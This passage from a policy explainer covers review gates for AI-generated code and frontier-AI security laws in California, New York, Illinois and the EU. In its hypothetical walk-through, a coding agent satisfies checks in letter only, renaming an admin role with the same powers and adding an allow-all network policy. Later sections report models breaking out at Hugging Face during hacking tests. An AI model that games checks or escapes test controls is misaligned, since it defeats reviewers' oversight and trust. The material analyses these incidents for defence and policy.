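    message: "Identify images by fingerprint."
```

The two expressions check every main container in the file. The rule takes effect only after an administrator adds a second file that switches it on. It doesn't check the temporary containers that prepare a program to start, or programs launched without a deployment. A company therefore needs a complete set of rules, people to maintain it, and a way to grant exceptions.

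Such rules are more useful with agents because agents can read an error message and try again within seconds. A company can also give agents the rules in advance. Doing so greatly helped Claude Opus 4 in the experiment by Vargas and colleagues, so agents may need few corrections.

Approved package lists work in a similar way. Booth and colleagues suggest a company store of vetted packages, with a record of approved versions. An agent that tries to install an invented package then gets an error, even if an attacker has registered the name. However, developers must wait for someone to approve each new package. The list also doesn't help when attackers take over a package already on it, as happened with TanStack, unless the company delays adopting new versions. The draft SSDF includes another useful check, a regular review of packages for changes of ownership.

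### Deciding what people must read

If engineers can't read everything, they should read the changes that could do the most damage. A company can sort changes automatically by the files they touch and the systems those files control:

| Blast radius | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Small | A script that runs on invented data | Automated checks only |
| Medium | A new button on a customer page | Automated checks, an AI reviewer and one engineer |
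| Large | Logins, access roles, network rules or the build system | The same checks and two engineers who know the system |
| Very large | Anything that can reach the model weights | The same as for large, plus a waiting period |

In the earlier example, reading the riskiest changes let fewer flaws through than reading a random selection, but only because the company could tell which changes were riskiest. A change may look harmless because its danger depends on something outside the change, as when an agent gives a public address to a service that trusts every request. An agent could also split one dangerous change into several that each look minor.

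Smaller changes would make careful reading more realistic. At 400 lines an hour, GitHub's average pull request would take at least 15 hours to review. If it were split into 15 parts, a reviewer could finish each part in one sitting and the company could undo one part without losing the rest, although the total review time would not fall. However, a reviewer may approve every part without seeing how the parts work together.

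The evidence for smaller changes is weaker than their popularity suggests. In Shaw's study, the gap between AI and human infrastructure code was widest in files with a single resource. Wu and colleagues found that agents' code was no less secure in larger tasks. Limiting the size of changes may help reviewers, but it probably won't lead agents to write safer code.

### One configuration, gate by gate

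The insecure Kubernetes file from earlier gave a download service control of the whole cluster and contained a readable password, among other faults. To see how the rules above work together, suppose an agent writes the same file at a company that has adopted all of them.

The agent works under its own identity and can reach only a test database. Its standing instructions are to keep passwords out of files and avoid the "latest" label. If it writes a password into a file anyway, the mistake is less serious because that password gives access only to invented data.

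The secret scanner runs before the file leaves the workspace. It might miss "example-password", which doesn't look like a typical key. A stricter rule catches it by rejecting any readable value in a setting whose name contains "password". The agent then moves the password to the company's secret store.

The repository's configuration rules reject the administrator role, the shared default account, the "latest" label and the privileged container. They also flag the file's missing resource limits and network policy. The agent corrects all six faults in a few minutes, but two of the corrections are poor, even though they satisfy the rules as written. It replaces the administrator role with a differently named role that has almost the same permissions, and it adds a network policy that allows every connection.

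A second AI model reviews the file against the task description and flags the open network policy. The agent then limits connections to the gateway, the database and DNS. The reviewer might still accept the new role because its name sounds reasonable.

The file changes access rights and network rules, so two engineers must read it. One asks why a service that only reads from a database needs any role in the cluster. It doesn't need one, so the agent removes the role. The file now resembles the corrected version shown earlier.

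The build service builds the program from the approved source and signs a record of the program's fingerprint. If an attacker puts a different program in the company's registry, it won't run, because its fingerprint won't match the signed record.

The Kubernetes cluster applies the configuration rules again in case someone tries to bypass the repository. It also normally stops an account from granting permissions it doesn't have. As long as the company's deployment account has narrow permissions, the cluster would have refused the administrator role even if every earlier gate had missed it. The company then releases the service, starting with a few servers.

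The pipeline stops every fault in the file, but other problems remain:

| Problem | Why the gates miss it | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The service's path traversal flaw | It is in the program, not in this file | Static analysis when the agent wrote the program |
| A customer can request another customer's file | No rule states who owns which file | A test that requests someone else's file |
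| The database account can read too much | Another team sets its permissions in the database | A regular review of database accounts |
| The cluster doesn't enforce network policies | The file is correct | A program that keeps trying a forbidden connection |
| An old administrator role is still active | The new file doesn't mention it | A comparison of the live cluster with the repository |

Most of these problems involve a fact that isn't in the file under review, so reading the file more carefully wouldn't reveal them. To find them, someone has to test the running system or write down a rule that everyone had taken for granted.

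### A new standard or stricter use of the old ones

The agencies' May guidance favors existing standards. According to Digital Watch, it advises organizations to treat the security of AI agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity instead of a separate discipline. Red Hat similarly advises companies to extend their current rules on review and security to AI-generated code.

Others think AI changes too much for that. In *Inside the New Joint Cyber Agency Guidance on Agentic AI*, the blogger jcmunera argues that most new technology fits existing rules on identity and governance with small adjustments, but that the gap is wider for agents. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) proposes a more radical change. People would write and maintain precise, machine-readable specifications, and models would generate the code from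 them. Automated checks would reject any code that broke a "constitution" of security rules.

Alenezi cites a 73% reduction in security defects under such a constitution. The figure seems to come from a case study by Marri, who devised the method, so it needs independent confirmation. As with formal proof, people must still write and review the specifications. Alenezi accepts that the approach isn't worthwhile for prototypes and other simple projects.

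The case for applying existing standards more strictly is stronger than the case for a separate one. Every fault in the Kubernetes file would be just as dangerous if a person had written it, and the rules that caught the faults apply to both human-written and AI-generated code. The SSDF already includes least privilege, vetted packages, secure default settings and code owners, although companies may treat these as optional. A separate standard would also make little sense at a company where AI writes 90% of the code, because it would apply to nearly everything.

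Under the old standards, a change can count as reviewed even if nobody has understood it. Closing this gap doesn't require a new standard, because NIST lets anyone write a "community profile" that adapts the SSDF to a particular use. SP 800-218A is one such profile, but in April 2026 NIST knew of none from outside the agency. A profile for AI-generated code could require companies to record the model used, give agents their own identities, and count an approval only if the reviewer has read the change.

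The last requirement is the hardest to enforce, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the reviewer has read the code. A company could test its reviewers by planting known flaws in some changes, counting how many they catch, and removing any they missed before the code is released. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images.

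## Whether the standards should be required by law

Most of the standards described so far are voluntary, and a company that adopts one can later drop it. Some people think this suits a technology that changes so quickly. Others want companies to disclose their security practices and let outsiders audit them, and some want stricter rules, with minimum defenses set by law. US state laws mostly require disclosure, and only Illinois also requires audits.

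### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Their main requirements apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

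*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including protecting "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by describing defenses at either RAND's SL2 or SL4, as long as it did what it described. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

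Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and quietly ran it in its own data centers, the company might never have to report the theft, even if it discovered it. OpenAI might not have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face either. Nothing public suggests that the incident injured anyone or did the $1 billion of damage that the law treats as catastrophic. It would have counted if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

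SB 53 does give some employees a way to expose hidden failures. If staff who manage these risks tell the attorney general that their company is ignoring its own framework, the law bars the company from punishing them.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to describe the same ten topics "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines rise to $3 million after the first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including further reporting requirements, so the state can update parts of the system without passing another law. But New York uses California's narrow definition of an incident.

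Illinois adds an outside check. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large companies must publish frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the company may require that they be read on its premises. The company then publishes a redacted report. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted material. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, lists the same maximum fines for Illinois as for New York.

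None of the three laws mentions AI-generated code or sets rules for protecting research secrets or customer data. Coding agents are covered only indirectly, because a framework must address catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models.

### European rules for models and software products

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that year.

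Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which comes close to SL3. The chapter lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, but companies may substitute others that achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because stealing the weaker model would add little danger.

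The Cyber Resilience Act is the European law that most clearly covers AI-generated code. Kemper explains that the act requires makers of software products to design them securely, assess their risks and provide security updates for at least five years. It applies to the finished product, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. It would therefore cover a coding agent that customers install, but not the private systems on which a company trains its models. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, most of these requirements apply from December 2027.

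Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, even if the attacks haven't injured anyone. Kemper notes that the US has no general law of this kind for software products.

| Law | What it protects | How strict it is | Who checks | AI-generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unreleased weights | The company chooses its practices and must follow them | Attorney general | Not mentioned |
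| New York RAISE Act | Unreleased weights | The same, with more detail | A state office and the attorney general | Not mentioned |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unreleased weights | The same as in California | An annual auditor from 2028 and the attorney general | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act and its code | Models and their physical infrastructure | "Adequate" security; signatories must plan for insiders and non-state attackers | European Commission | No separate rules |
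| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Software products sold in the EU | Secure design, risk assessment and updates | Mostly the manufacturer, supervised by national authorities | Covered as part of the product |

### Voluntary commitments

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can change them quickly, as Anthropic has done with its scaling policy. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 19 months after the legislature passed it in June 2025, according to Pozza, Scott and White. If AI's hacking abilities double every four months, as the UK assessment cited earlier suggests, they grow about 27-fold over those 19 months.

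Even the definition of a frontier model may become outdated, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If that requirement still halves about every eight months, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, with about a quarter as many by January 2027. Losing the new model's weights could be just as dangerous, but none of the three state laws would cover them. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

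A company may also promise more when it won't be fined for breaking the promise. Anthropic keeps two documents for this reason. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy SB 53 and similar laws, while its scaling policy remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law.

The main weakness of voluntary commitments is that companies can withdraw them under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did with its implied promise to pause development. Such commitments therefore offer outsiders little protection.

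### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure laws are meant to make companies' promises enforceable without fixing the technical details. When California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he wrote that any framework must "keep pace with the technology itself". A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53, its successor, as a narrower, "light-touch" law based on transparency. Under SB 53, companies can update their practices whenever they like, but they must publish and justify material changes within 30 days. They also can't make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

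The drawback of legally requiring companies to follow their own security frameworks is that a vague or modest framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one. Suppose one company promises to review every request for access to its weights within an hour, while another promises only "appropriate access controls". If both take a day, only the first has clearly broken the law, even though their security is the same.

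Audits help establish whether a company keeps its promises, but the Illinois audit doesn't assess whether those promises are strict enough. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't using its monitoring tool during hacking tests, but that would have been a violation only if the company's framework covered such monitoring. The audit would probably have missed Anthropic's misconfigured publishing system, because that system held no model weights.

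Legislators have struggled to pass audit requirements. According to another California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a requirement for audits from 2030 from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. New York's final law also omits audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois kept its audits but delayed them by a year. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments responding to concerns from Anthropic and others clarified who could do the audits and how company secrets would be protected.

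Illinois also lets companies choose their auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had pollution auditors for some industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a plant complied with pollution limits, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. A state could assign and pay AI security auditors in the same way, although security is harder to measure than pollution.

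Congress has not passed a security standard for frontier AI companies. One bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit these companies, according to DLA Piper (2026). Licensing could keep out unqualified auditors, but it wouldn't by itself set the level of security a company must meet. Any federal law could also override state laws. Illinois passed its AI safety law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

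### Binding technical requirements

Supporters of binding rules argue that disclosure leaves the most important decision, how much protection is enough, to companies that don't bear most of the risk. A shared minimum would also help a careful company, because its competitors could no longer gain an advantage by spending less on security.

The advocacy group ARI points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. ARI wants federal agencies to turn the industry's best practices into standards and hold companies to them. An agency could revise those standards without waiting for Congress.

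The argument that technical rules age quickly applies more to some rules than to others. RAND's deadlines for installing updates, for example, are already too long to stop some attackers. But blocking outgoing traffic by default, limiting each account's access and keeping keys out of public code have been good practice for decades. These kinds of protection were also missing in many of the known incidents. A law could require these basics and let an agency set numbers such as update deadlines.

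Compliance work can also displace security work, since time engineers spend documenting a control is time they can't spend testing it. Kemper warns that AI makes this worse because a coding agent can write a risk assessment that looks plausible but doesn't reflect how the software works. If a regulator accepts documents as proof, a company can now produce them with almost no effort. Regulators would learn more from a live test, such as checking whether a program inside a supposedly isolated network can reach the internet.

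Penalties must also be large enough to change a company's decision. In the earlier example with invented figures, spending the best amount for society would leave the company about $11.4 million worse off than its cheapest choice. A $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to spend that amount, even if the state caught every violation. If the state caught only one in four, the fine would have to be about $46 million.

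This favors a short list of binding requirements that regulators can test, with penalties that scale with company size. It doesn't favor making all of SL5 compulsory now, because parts of the standard are unfinished and nobody knows how much it would slow research.

### Investigations so far

The known US investigations are based on consumer protection law, not the new AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating in the summer of 2026 and later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

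The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that exaggerates its security may face more legal risk than one that promises little. The agency has used this power against companies with poor data security for years, but courts have limited how it can do so. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" security without saying what the company had to do. That ruling strengthens the case for specific requirements.

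States have concentrated on the Hugging Face break-in. On August 3, Alabama and 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it controlled them responsibly, according to *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (Novaknown, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama opened its own investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state has not concluded that OpenAI did.

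Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that on December 6 the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers and could open formal investigations that month. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter sales rate. That is about 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

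It is less clear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption applies to tests of unreleased models. If they are right, Europe's strictest penalties would not apply to the kind of test that caused the most serious known break-in.

### Liability, insurance and purchasing

Liability would make companies pay for harm to outsiders without prescribing which controls to use. A company that expected to pay for everyone's losses would voluntarily choose the level of security that is best for society. A liability rule also wouldn't become outdated as attacks changed.

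Banking offers some evidence that liability improves security. When customers disputed cash machine withdrawals, US banks generally had to refund them unless the bank could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could often blame the customer. The security researcher Ross Anderson found that British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though US banks may have spent less on security. Liability seems to have led the US banks to spend more effectively.

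Liability is harder to apply to AI companies because a victim would have to prove that a stolen model caused the harm, and the theft itself might be secret. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company owns. Kemper says that liability for faulty software has so far been less effective than its supporters hoped, partly because companies limit their warranties. The New York and Illinois laws don't let private citizens sue for violations, though New York's leaves duties under other laws in place.

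Insurers can demand better security before they sell a policy. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began requiring multifactor login, which probably helped it spread. But since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve defenses against criminals than against the state-backed attackers who most worry the critics.

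Customers can also require security measures in their contracts. Anthropic, for example, requires suppliers that handle its data or infrastructure to keep a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* advises employers to ask AI vendors whether they comply with SB 53. However, Kemper notes that customer demand has had little effect on software security in general.

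The US Defense Department's experience suggests that buyers have to check suppliers' security claims. The department required contractors to follow a NIST standard for protecting sensitive information, but in 2019 its inspector general found that the contractors it audited did not follow the standard consistently. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification program that will require outside assessments for many contracts. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could set similar conditions for frontier AI companies. Those conditions would have less influence on a company that could afford to lose the contracts.

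### Government help against foreign spies

None of these measures would let a company stop an attack by a leading state without government help. A law can require companies to run background checks, but only a government can check applicants against its intelligence files. Its agencies may also know that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a particular company or has tampered with a certain kind of equipment.

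The National Security Agency already gives US defense contractors threat information and free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious sites. If AI companies received similar help, taxpayers would pay part of the cost of protecting private firms. That is easier to justify if the firms must first meet a minimum standard themselves, since public help could otherwise replace spending they should have done anyway.

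Closer cooperation also has risks. An agency that helps protect a model may gain access to it or influence over who can use it, and foreign staff may find it harder to get the necessary clearance. A company might also hesitate to report a weakness to an agency if regulators could use the report to fine it. Governments could reduce that problem by separating the people who help companies from those who punish them, though both groups would still need to know about serious incidents.
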